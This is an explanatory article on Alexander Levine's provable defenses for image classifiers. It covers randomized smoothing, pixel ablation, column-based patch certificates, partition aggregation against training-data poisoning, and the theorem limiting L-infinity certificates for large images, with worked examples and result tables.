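# Alexander Levine's provable defenses and what their guarantees cover

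## What a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that builds classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that their answer will stay the same if an attacker changes the input by less than a stated amount. Alexander Levine, a computer scientist who earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland, designed several such classifiers for images with his adviser Soheil Feizi and other colleagues. Some of their guarantees also cover tampering with the examples a classifier learns from.

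The work responds to a weakness of ordinary neural networks. An attacker can usually compute a change to a correctly labeled photograph that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the network mislabel it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

The obvious response was to train networks to withstand the attacks known at the time. The most successful such method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. But when an attack fails against a network, the designer learns only that this attack failed, and a better search may still succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that stronger attacks later broke most of these defenses; one of the papers they cite, by Carlini and Wagner, bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.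 Certificates avoid this problem because a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Attack sizes and two kinds of accuracy

A proof needs an exact threat model, which is the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make, with a limit on their size. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that work on certificates mostly assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The guarantee therefore does not rely on keeping these details secret. It depends entirely on the size limit, and size can be measured in several ways.

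Four distances recur. The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ, the L1 distance is the sum of the changes, the L2 distance is their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the L-infinity distance is the largest single change. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white:

| Change to the image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
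|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel brighter by 0.3, another darker by 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The single white pixel and the faint brightening are equally large changes in L2. In L-infinity, the white pixel is a hundred times larger, while in L0, the brightening is ten thousand times larger. A guarantee stated in one distance can therefore offer almost no protection against an attack that is small only in another.

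A certificate is a proved lower bound on the size of any change to a given input that could alter a classifier's answer. Levine explains on his website that the classifier returns a radius along with its label, and no change smaller than that radius will alter the label. The certificate covers only the label's stability, so a classifier can mistake a cat for a dog and still return a large certificate. Because the certificate is a lower bound, the nearest adversarial example may be much farther away than the radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance, so the network's true robustness on that input lies between the two bounds.

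Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share that it labels correctly with a certificate of at least that size. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test images correctly, with certificates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, and gets the other two wrong, with certificates of 0.5 and 1.2. Its clean accuracy is 80%. Its certified accuracy is 50% at size 0.5, since five of the correct answers have certificates that large, and 20% at size 1.0. The two wrong answers never count, however large their certificates. The classifier's median certified robustness is 0.6, the largest attack size at which its certified accuracy is still 50%.

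### Randomized smoothing

Computing a certificate for a neural network directly is hard. Li and colleagues explain that the exact problem is NP-complete and that exact methods have not scaled to networks of common size. Faster methods compute a conservative bound, often by tracking layer by layer how far a change to the input could spread, but these bounds tend to be loose. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none of these methods had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

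Randomized smoothing avoids the difficulty by leaving the network unanalyzed. It uses the network as a base classifier, whose answers on many randomly altered copies of an image are combined by vote, and it certifies the vote. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique with weaker guarantees; Cohen and colleagues gave it the form from which most later work starts:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add to every pixel value in every copy an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
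2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most frequent label.
4. Convert the vote shares into an L2 radius.

The guarantee comes from overlap. The noise is much larger than the attack, so the noisy copies of an attacked image look statistically much like the noisy copies of the original, and the base classifier's votes on the two sets cannot differ by much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. Among all conceivable base classifiers with that same p, the one most vulnerable to a given change has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change. After a change of L2 size d, its probability of giving the winning label is still

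Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. No other base classifier does worse. As long as this quantity stays above one half, the label still wins, which is the case whenever d is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). If the probability q of the runner-up label is also known, the radius becomes

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If σ = 0.5 and the winner gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73. An attacker who stays below that radius could shift a single pixel value by about 186 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, or a thousand values by about 6 steps each.

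The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its size or design. R is the largest radius that p and q alone can guarantee, because for every change larger than R, there is some base classifier with the same p and q for which the smoothed classifier's answer would change. Real networks are usually more robust than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with changes of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, they changed its answer on 17% of the images. With changes of up to twice the radius, they changed it on 53%.

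What the theorem does not supply is a base classifier that copes with noise. A network trained on clean photographs has never met the speckled copies that smoothing produces, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The choice of σ then sets a trade-off. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it also wipes out detail that the base classifier needs. These are their ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius:

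| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, and no other certified defense worked on ImageNet at all at the time.

### What sampling costs

The formula requires the true probabilities p and q, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. One can only estimate them by drawing noisy copies of the input and counting the labels the network gives them. The result is a Monte Carlo certificate, which is computed from random samples and holds only with a stated high probability. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds, and put that value into the formula.

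The most obvious drawback of certification is that it is slow. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small images in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Only 500 ImageNet images were certified, which at that rate takes about 15 hours of computing. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 copies, but with so few copies the vote was too close to call on 12% of the images, and the procedure abstained. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave the true vote almost tied and make a classifier working from samples abstain repeatedly, even though the certificate is valid.

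Each certificate also has some probability of being false. Cohen and colleagues limited this probability to 0.1%. Yang and colleagues used the same limit for their L1 defense, the strongest earlier method with which Levine and Feizi (2021) compared their own in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*. Across ten thousand images, a 0.1% limit allows up to ten false certificates on average. Lowering the limit reduces the certified radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ at a failure probability of one in a thousand and about 3.6σ at one in a million.

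That ceiling comes from sampling. When every copy agrees, the true radius might be unlimited, but a finite sample cannot prove that p equals 1. Increasing the sample from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises the ceiling only from about 2.5σ to 3.8σ.

The radius also shrinks because of how researchers usually handle the runner-up. Estimating a separate bound for every label would add statistical error, so the standard procedure bounds only p and assumes that all the remaining votes could have gone to a single rival, setting q to 1 − p. In the example above, this reduces the radius from 0.73 to 0.64 even before any allowance for sampling error. Levine and Feizi point out that the procedure can certify nothing when the winner holds half the votes or fewer. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 25%, again with σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.14, but the standard procedure gives none.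 If the label is right, such an image counts toward clean accuracy but not toward certified accuracy at any attack size.

Yang and colleagues' L1 method also used this shortcut, with 64 copies for the guess and 100,000 for the estimate. Levine and Feizi timed it on CIFAR-10 at the highest noise level they tested, where it took 13.44 seconds per image. Their own method, which counts every vote instead of sampling, took 0.41 seconds.

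### Levine's two problems

Levine graduated from Brown University in 2016 and then joined Feizi's group at Maryland, where he did his research on certificates. He received a master's degree there in 2020, according to the notice for his *PhD Defense*, and his doctorate in August 2023. He then moved to the University of Texas at Austin as a postdoctoral fellow and worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. UT Austin's *Students* page, which also includes former postdoctoral fellows, dates that post from 2023 to 2025 and lists his current job as member of the technical staff on OpenAI's Safety Oversight team.

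Levine's dissertation, *Scalable Methods for Robust Machine Learning*, aimed to remove two limitations of the certificates then available. One was that they were only probabilistic. Only smoothing worked at the scale of ImageNet, and it generally relied on Monte Carlo certificates. Levine wanted deterministic certificates, which are computed by counting every vote and hold with certainty. Gaussian noise makes this impractical because it can produce too many noisy copies of an image to check. An exact count requires altering the image in a way that produces few enough variants for the base classifier to label them all.

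The other limitation was that a certificate applies only to the distance in which it is stated, and many plausible attacks are not small under any of the usual distances. A sticker on a road sign, for example, can change a compact group of pixels by any amount. Turning a black square of five by five pixels white in a grayscale image is a change of L2 size 5, far beyond any radius in the ImageNet results above. The dissertation covers such patch attacks, and also Wasserstein attacks, where the size of a change depends on how far brightness moves across the image, so a shift between neighboring pixels counts as small. It also covers poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model by inserting, removing or altering training examples and leaves the image to be classified unchanged. A certificate against poisoning has to bound the number of training examples an attacker would have to tamper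 with before the answer on a given image could change.

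## How hiding data and counting votes yields exact guarantees

Most of Levine's certificates rest on one argument about votes. The defense runs the base classifier many times, each time on a different part of the data with the rest hidden, and returns the most frequent answer. An attacker who changes a small part of the data doesn't change the input to most of these runs, so their votes stay the same. If the attack can affect at most a share Δ of the votes, then at worst all of those votes move from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses Δ and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The answer therefore can't change if the original lead was larger than 2Δ.

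If the winner has 70% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, for example, an attack that reaches less than 25% of the votes cannot change the answer. A lead cannot exceed 100%, so this argument gives no guarantee once an attack can reach half the votes. Each run should therefore use enough data for the network to classify, but little enough that few runs include attacked data.

### Hiding random pixels

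Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, applied the argument to L0 attacks, which may change a few pixels by any amount. Their method keeps k of the image's d pixels, chosen at random, hides the others, and has the base classifier label what remains. If the attacker has changed ρ pixels, a copy is unaffected as long as none of those pixels is among the k. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(d, k) possible copies, of which C(d − ρ, k) avoid the attack. So

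Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With 45 pixels kept and 8 attacked, Δ is about 0.38. Like Cohen and colleagues, Levine and Feizi bounded only the winner's share, so the winner must keep a majority under attack. To be certified, it therefore needs more than 0.5 + Δ, or about 88%, of the votes before the attack. With 12 attacked pixels, Δ exceeds one half, so no prediction can be certified, even if the vote is unanimous.

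The base classifier has to distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encoded each grayscale pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). They encoded a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which matches no shade of gray. Lee and colleagues, who worked on L0 certificates at the same time, instead replaced hidden pixels with random values, so their base classifier had no direct information about which pixels were genuine.

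Levine and Feizi calculated how much information ablated and noisy copies keep about an ImageNet-sized image, counting each of its 150,528 color values separately and assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. An ablated copy with just under 10% of the values kept carries 116,168 bits of information about the original, while a noisy copy that keeps 10% on average carries about 50,590. The median certificates were correspondingly larger with ablation than with noise, at 8 pixels versus 4 on MNIST and 16 versus 1 on ImageNet. How the missing pixels are marked matters much less. When Levine and Feizi marked them with the average gray of the training images, the median fell only from 8 to 7 on MNIST and did not change on CIFAR-10, probably because few real pixels have exactly that shade.

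There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, which is too many to count every vote. Levine and Feizi instead computed Monte Carlo certificates with 95% confidence, using 1,000 copies to pick the label and 10,000 more to bound its share of the votes. Repeating the MNIST and ImageNet runs with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence did not change the medians.

### Counting every column

A patch attack can change the pixels in an m×m square anywhere in the image. Randomized ablation covers this in principle, since a 5×5 patch changes at most 25 pixels. But if each copy keeps 45 pixels of an MNIST image, about 78% of the copies include at least one of those 25, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the result.

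The attacked pixels lie together, however, so Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, kept a block of pixels instead of scattered ones. In an 8×8-pixel image with a 3×3 patch, four scattered pixels overlap the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block overlaps it 25% of the time.

The version that worked best keeps one vertical column of width s and hides the rest of the image. The column can start at any horizontal position and wraps around at the edge of the image. It touches a patch of width m if it starts at one of the patch's m horizontal positions or one of the s − 1 positions just to the left. So the patch can affect at most m + s − 1 votes, wherever it is and whatever it shows.

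CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, which gives 32 columns. With m = 5 and s = 4, a patch touches 8 of them and can cut the lead by 16. Suppose 22 columns vote for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 4 for neither. An attack that turned 8 cat votes into dog votes would produce a tie at 14. Levine and Feizi settled ties in favor of the label with the lower number in the list of classes, so a lead of 16 is enough if that label is "cat", and a lead of 17 is needed if it is "dog".

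Certifying the image takes 32 runs of the network, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for randomized ablation, and the result holds with certainty. Exact counting also gives larger certificates because it uses the runner-up's actual vote count instead of assuming that a single rival received all the other votes. With otherwise similar column methods, random sampling certified 50% of CIFAR-10 validation images against 5×5 patches, and exact counting certified 57%.

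Dropping that assumption also makes it useful to let the network abstain. Many columns of an MNIST image are entirely black, and a network forced to guess from one of them would often vote for the wrong label. Letting it abstain or vote for several labels at once raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22% to 53%, but made little difference on CIFAR-10, where every column shows part of the picture.

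Training on CIFAR-10 also took only about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 15.4 hours for the earlier certified patch defense by Chiang and colleagues.

### Hiding training examples

Against poisoning, the data to hide is the training set, and each vote comes from a separately trained network. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a method of that name, DPA for short:

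1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by means of a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Run all k networks on the image to be classified.
4. Return the most frequent label, with ties going to the lower-numbered one.

For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, and its remainder after division by k determines which part the image goes into. The assignment must depend on the example alone. If it depended on the example's place in the file, an attacker could insert one image at the top, shift all the others into new parts, and so affect every vote. Training must also be repeatable, or an unchanged part might produce a different network the next time. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples within each part and fixed the random seed.

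Inserting or deleting one example then changes one part, one network and at most one vote. If n_c networks vote for the winning label c, the certificate is

⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all other labels c′, the term 1[c′ < c] adds one vote if c′ would win a tie, and the outer brackets round down to a whole number. Suppose 50 networks split 35 to 15. The certificate is 10 if the winner also wins ties. If the runner-up wins them, the formula gives (35 − 16)/2 = 9.5, which rounds down to 9.

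These numbers count insertions and deletions. Altering an example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. A certificate of 10 therefore covers five altered examples.

DPA is a derandomized version of randomized ablation. A direct adaptation would train each network on its own random sample of the data, and estimating the vote shares with confidence would take a very large number of networks. DPA avoids the estimate by splitting the data into disjoint parts, but its Δ is slightly more pessimistic because, in the worst case, every poisoned example lands in a different part. For 200 flipped labels in a training set of 60,000, with 50 labels per network, Levine and Feizi calculated that random samples would expose 15.4% of the networks to a flipped label, while disjoint parts expose at most 16.7%.

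Most of the computation is in training, but each network learns from only a small part of the data. On a single processor, 50 CIFAR-10 networks take about a minute and a half each, or about 75 minutes in total, and 1,200 MNIST networks take about 20 seconds each, or about 6.6 hours in total. The networks can also train in parallel.

If the attacker can only flip labels, the images can be trusted and there is no need to hide them. The semi-supervised variant, SS-DPA, lets every network use all the training images but only the labels in its own part. It first learns general visual features from the unlabeled images, once for the whole ensemble, and then trains the k classifiers on top of them. Instead of hashing the images, it sorts them into a fixed order and deals them out to the parts in turn, which keeps the parts equal in size. Flipping a label does not move an image to another part, so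 each flip can change only one vote, and the same formula applies to flipped labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues already had an exact certificate against label flips, but only for linear classifiers, while SS-DPA works with deep networks.

### Splitting the brightness scale

Hiding whole pixels works against an attacker who changes a few of them completely. But an L1 attack may change every pixel slightly, so that no selection of pixels avoids it. In their 2021 paper on L1 certificates, Levine and Feizi therefore hid part of the information about each pixel's brightness.

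Brightness runs from 0 to 1. For each pixel, the method draws a splitting point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least one half and sets the noise level. If s is below 1, it splits the brightness scale in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. With s = 0.6, pixels of brightness 0.1 and 0.5 both become 0.3, and a pixel of brightness 0.7 becomes 0.8. If s is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value was, which in effect marks it as missing.

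Now compare an image with an attacked version in which pixel i has changed by δᵢ. The two versions of that pixel come out differently only if the splitting point falls between them, and the probability of this is |δᵢ|/2λ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. So the probability that the two noisy copies differ anywhere is at most

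Δ = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|) / 2λ,

which is the attack's L1 size divided by 2λ. A lead of more than 2Δ is safe, so the certified radius is λ times the lead. At the highest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested, λ is about 6.06, and a lead of 40 percentage points certifies an L1 radius of about 2.4.

The union bound holds however the events are related, so the splitting points of different pixels need not be independent, and this makes an exact count possible. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/q, with q = 255. All splitting points between the same two steps have the same effect, so each point has only 2λq distinct positions. With independent points, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 color values would have (2λq)³⁰⁷² possible copies, a number with more than 10,000 digits. Levine and Feizi instead gave each color value a fixed offset, chosen once before training, and obtained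 all the splitting points by adding a single number to the offsets, wrapping around to zero at 2λ. That number has only 2λq possible values, so running the network once for each value counts every vote.

Because the pixels have different offsets, each copy at the highest noise level gives some information about roughly 8% of the values, and a different 8% each time. If all pixels shared one splitting point, about 92% of those copies would be uniformly gray.

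At this noise level (σ = 3.5, where σ is λ divided by √3), the exact count takes about 3,090 evaluations, while the method of Yang and colleagues takes 100,000 samples. This is why the exact count was about 30 times faster per image. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the noise, but it stayed well below that of sampling at every level tested.

Yang and colleagues added independent uniform random noise to each pixel. Levine and Feizi showed with a two-pixel example that adding one shared random number to every pixel would not have worked for this method. The images (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) have an L1 distance of 0.4. With independent noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the probability of any answer can differ between these images by at most 0.4. Suppose instead that both pixels receive the same random number, and the base classifier answers "yes" whenever the first pixel exceeds the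 second by more than 0.4. The shared number cancels out of the difference, which remains 0.6 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. The classifier always answers "yes" to the first image and never to the second, so the probability changes by 1 and the guarantee fails.

With one shared splitting point between 0 and 1, the copies of these two images differ only when the point falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. That happens 40% of the time, as the bound allows.

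### Fractional distances

The same construction covers a family of distances that lie between L0 and L1. Each distance is the sum of |δᵢ|^p over all pixels, for some p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, turning one black pixel white has size 1, while brightening a hundred pixels by 0.01 has size 10, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. In L1 both changes have size 1. A smaller p thus increases the measured size of a change that is spread over many pixels.

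In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) obtained certificates for these distances by varying the width of the bins into which cuts divide the brightness scale. When the bin width is fixed, the probability that a cut separates two values rises linearly with the distance between them, reaching 1 when that distance equals the bin width. If each pixel's bin width is random, these lines average into a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. With the right mix of widths, the curve is exactly |δ|^p/α, where α sets the noise level. The union bound then gives Δ as the sum of |δᵢ|^p divided by α. With α = 18 and a lead of 40 points, the certificate covers any change whose sum is below 3.6, such as three pixels turned from black to white.

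Exact counting is harder here because the ideal mix gives different widths unequal probabilities. Levine and Feizi used an optimization program to find a list of 1,000 equally likely outcomes in which the probability of separation is at most 0.02 below the target curve. The probability never exceeds the curve, so the guarantee remains exact. A larger α adds outcomes in which the pixel is hidden altogether, so certifying an image takes 1,000α evaluations, or 18,000 at α = 18.

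Levine and Feizi acknowledge that fractional attacks have not yet appeared in practice, so the need for this defense is less clear. They present it as a precaution.

The limiting case p = 0 may be more useful, because it yields an exact version of randomized ablation. Each pixel appears in exactly one of α copies, much as each training example in DPA belongs to one part. On ImageNet, the exact version took at most 100 evaluations and 0.13 seconds per image on one graphics processor, while the randomized method took 16 seconds on four, though the difference in time was partly due to other differences in the software. On his website, Levine describes the two methods' performance as similar, but the paper reports somewhat smaller certificates for the exact version, particularly on ImageNet.

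### Wasserstein smoothing

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certified defense against Wasserstein attacks, but this early method did not produce an exact count. In these attacks, the size of a change is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it travels. Levine and Feizi scaled each image so that its total brightness is 1, so moving 1% of the brightness by two pixels has size 0.02.

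Any such move breaks down into flows between neighboring pixels, and if distance is measured along the grid, the Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest total flow that turns one into the other. This total is an L1 distance, only between flows and not between pixel values. Levine and Feizi could therefore add random noise to the flows and use an existing L1 certificate. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, the certified radius for straight-line distances is

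R = (σ/4) × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, R is about 0.007, the equivalent of moving 0.7% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tests the method on time series instead of images. Smoothing recovered some accuracy against small attacks but gave no reasonable defense against changes of about 0.06.

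An MNIST image has 1,512 pairs of neighboring pixels, and the method draws a separate, continuous random flow for each pair. This makes the number of possible copies infinite, so Levine and Feizi again used 10,000 samples and a 95% confidence level.

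## What the guarantees cost in accuracy and where they are impossible

Each defense has a setting that trades the accuracy of single votes against the share of them that an attacker can reach.

The setting in randomized ablation is k, the number of pixels kept. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi measured a clean accuracy of 74.9% at k = 10, 96.7% at k = 45 and 98.8% at k = 100. The median certified robustness was 0, 8 and 4 pixels, respectively. An attacked pixel appears in about 6% of the copies at k = 45 and about 13% at k = 100. By then most votes are already correct, so the extra pixels expose more copies to the attack and add little accuracy.

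Column width has the same effect in the patch defense. On MNIST validation images with a 5×5 patch, Levine and Feizi got 53.2% certified accuracy and 96.8% clean accuracy using columns 2 pixels wide. With columns 9 pixels wide, clean accuracy rose to 98.8% and certified accuracy fell to 8.2%. The best width hardly depended on patch size, so one trained network can defend against patches of several sizes.

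In DPA, splitting the training data into more parts leaves less data for each voting network. When Levine and Feizi went from 1,200 parts to 3,000 on MNIST, the average accuracy of a single network dropped from 77% to 50%. The combined vote lost only 2.5 points of clean accuracy, and the median certificate grew from 448 to 509 insertions or deletions. Adding parts reduces accuracy more on harder images, as the CIFAR-10 rows below show.

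### Results from 2019 to 2021

| Defense | Test | Clean accuracy | Guarantee | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation (2019) | CIFAR-10, k = 75 | 78.25% | median 7 pixels | unprotected network: 93.02% clean |
| Randomized ablation (2019) | ImageNet, k = 1,000 | 61.00% | median 16 pixels | unprotected network: 76.15% clean |
| Columns (2020) | CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch | 83.82% | 57.58% certified | Chiang and colleagues: 30.3% certified, 47.8% clean |
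| Columns (2020) | ImageNet, 42×42 patch | 44.6% | 13.9% certified | no earlier certificate |
| DPA (2020) | CIFAR-10, 50 parts | 70.16% | median 9 insertions or deletions | no earlier certificate |
| DPA (2020) | CIFAR-10, 250 parts | 55.65% | median 5 insertions or deletions | no earlier certificate |
| SS-DPA (2020) | CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts | 89.02% | median 392 flipped labels | Rosenfeld and colleagues: median 175 |
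| Splitting noise (2021) | CIFAR-10, L1 radius 4 | 54.96% | 36.46% certified | Yang and colleagues: 27.12% certified, 57.49% clean |

Randomized ablation lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points on both datasets. The median certificate on ImageNet looks small partly because every misclassified image counts as a failure. Among the 61% of images that the classifier gets right, the median is 33 pixels.

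On MNIST, the certificates were much smaller than the smallest attacks found. The classifier with k = 45 had a median certificate of 8 pixels, but a published attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat it. The same attack needed 22 pixels against the best of the other defenses compared, which had no certificate but had a clean accuracy of 99.0%.

The patch defense beat the method of Chiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 in both clean and certified accuracy. On MNIST, their method certified more images, 60.4% compared with 52.4% for the column defense. On ImageNet, the column defense's certified accuracy of 13.9% is about what the best uncertified defense of the time retained under an attack by Chiang and colleagues. That uncertified defense had a clean accuracy of 71%, about 26 points higher than the column defense's, but no later patch attack of that size can reduce the column defense's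 accuracy below 13.9%.

Using more parts helps DPA against larger attacks, although the two DPA rows seem to show only a disadvantage. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that, against 10 insertions or deletions, DPA certifies 46% of the images with 50 parts and 44% with 250. Against 20, it certifies 19% with 50 parts and 34% with 250. The median doesn't reflect this advantage because the 250-part classifier has a clean accuracy of 55.65%, so it falls below the 50% mark after losing only a few images.

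For L1 attacks, the advantage over Yang and colleagues grows with the radius. At radius 0.5 it is about one point, 72.25% against 71.09%. At medium noise levels, Levine and Feizi traced most of the gain to exact counting. At high noise levels, they traced it mainly to how the noise marks missing pixels. Splitting noise sets all of these pixels to 0.5, while additive noise gives them a wide range of meaningless values that the network must learn to ignore.

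### Later records for images

These figures were the best of their time for most of the threat models, but later methods have passed several of them. PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reached about 62% certified and 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, roughly the same share as the 42×42 patch in the ImageNet test above. It does the opposite of the column method, masking a small area at a time and giving an ordinary network the rest of the image, so single predictions stay accurate. In 2023, Voráček and Hein improved the certificates for L1 attacks by using the fact that pixel values must lie between 0 and 1.

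None of Levine's exact counts covers L2 distance, but Lipschitz networks provide deterministic guarantees for it. Their training limits how fast any label's score can change as the input changes. If no score can change by more than c per unit of distance and the top score leads by g, the predicted label cannot change within a radius of g/(2c). Computing this certificate takes one run of the network, without votes or samples. In 2023 Hu and colleagues trained a Lipschitz network with deterministic L2 certificates on ImageNet, so smoothing was no longer the only method that worked at that scale.

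### A limit that tightens with the number of pixels

The table has no row for L-infinity attacks, which are among the most studied. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that the usual kind of smoothing can give only small certificates against these attacks on large images.

The theorem covers every Lp distance, which for p of 1 or more is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|^p. L2 is the case p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows without bound. Let d be the number of values in the image. The noise must be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each value receives its own random number from the same distribution. That distribution must be continuous and symmetric around zero, with standard deviation σ. Let a be the winner's share of the votes, at least one half, and b the runner-up's share.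 Then no certificate computed from a and b alone can exceed

r = σ/(2√2) × d^(1/p − 1/2) × (1/√(1 − a) + 1/√b).

For p = 2, the exponent of d is zero, so the bound does not depend on image size. For any larger p, the exponent is negative, so the bound shrinks as images grow.

The proof constructs one base classifier that has the given vote shares and is easy to attack:

1. The classifier adds up all d values of a noisy copy and compares the total with that of the original image. If the total has risen by no more than s₁, it answers "one", and if it has risen by at least s₂, it answers "two". The thresholds s₁ and s₂ are chosen to make the vote shares exactly a and b.
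2. The attacker adds a small amount ε to every value, which raises the total by dε. Because the noise is symmetric, the two labels tie when dε reaches (s₁ + s₂)/2. An attack with ε just above (s₁ + s₂)/(2d) therefore changes the answer, and its Lp size is ε × d^(1/p).
3. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. The noise in the total has standard deviation σ√d, so s₁ is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − a)) and s₂ is at most σ√d/√(2b).
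4. Putting these limits into the size of the attack gives the bound.

The attack pushes all the values in the same direction, so its effect on the total grows in proportion to d, while the effect of independent noise grows only as √d because the noise partly cancels out. A real network is unlikely to behave like this classifier, but a certificate based only on the vote shares cannot rule that out.

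An ImageNet-sized image has 150,528 color values, and the square root of that is about 388. Take σ = 0.5, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01. For L-infinity the bound becomes

0.5/(2√2 × 388) × (10 + 10) ≈ 0.0091, or about 2.3/255.

Gaussian smoothing achieves less. Its L2 radius here is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of ε to every value has L2 size 388ε, so the L-infinity radius is 1.16/388 ≈ 0.0030, or about 0.8/255, which is less than one brightness step. No other noise of this kind could guarantee more than two steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer values, so with the same noise and vote shares, the L-infinity radius and the two-step limit would both be seven times larger.

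Choosing a different noise distribution helps little. For a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, Kumar and colleagues proved a second upper bound on the certified radius, within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate when the vote is nearly unanimous. Uniform noise between −h and h does far worse. Its L-infinity radius is below 2h/d even if every vote agrees, or about 0.003/255 for σ = 0.5 on ImageNet.

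The bounds still depend on the vote shares, so a noise distribution that made images easier for networks to classify might have compensated by raising the winning class's share. Kumar and colleagues trained separate CIFAR-10 networks on several noise shapes and found that this share depended on σ and hardly at all on the shape.

Cohen and colleagues had suggested that because larger images repeat much of their information across neighboring pixels, a network might tolerate noise that grows as √d, which would cancel the loss. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this in CIFAR-10 images scaled to 8, 16 and 32 pixels across. With σ = 0.12, accuracy improved enough at higher resolution for the certificates to grow. But from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, whose photographs are also harder to classify, the certificates for p above 2 shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts with σ = 0.25.

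### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits one way of proving robustness, but it does not rule out classifiers that withstand L-infinity attacks, or proofs based on the network itself, such as those for Lipschitz networks. Kumar and colleagues pointed out that a certificate using more than the two vote shares could in principle be larger.

Li, Zhang, Xie and Li pursued that possibility in 2022 with double sampling, which also measures the votes under a second noise distribution. The extra measurement rules out some of the worst-case classifiers. They proved that, under assumptions about the base classifier, the L2 radius can grow as √d, the rate needed to keep the L-infinity radius constant.

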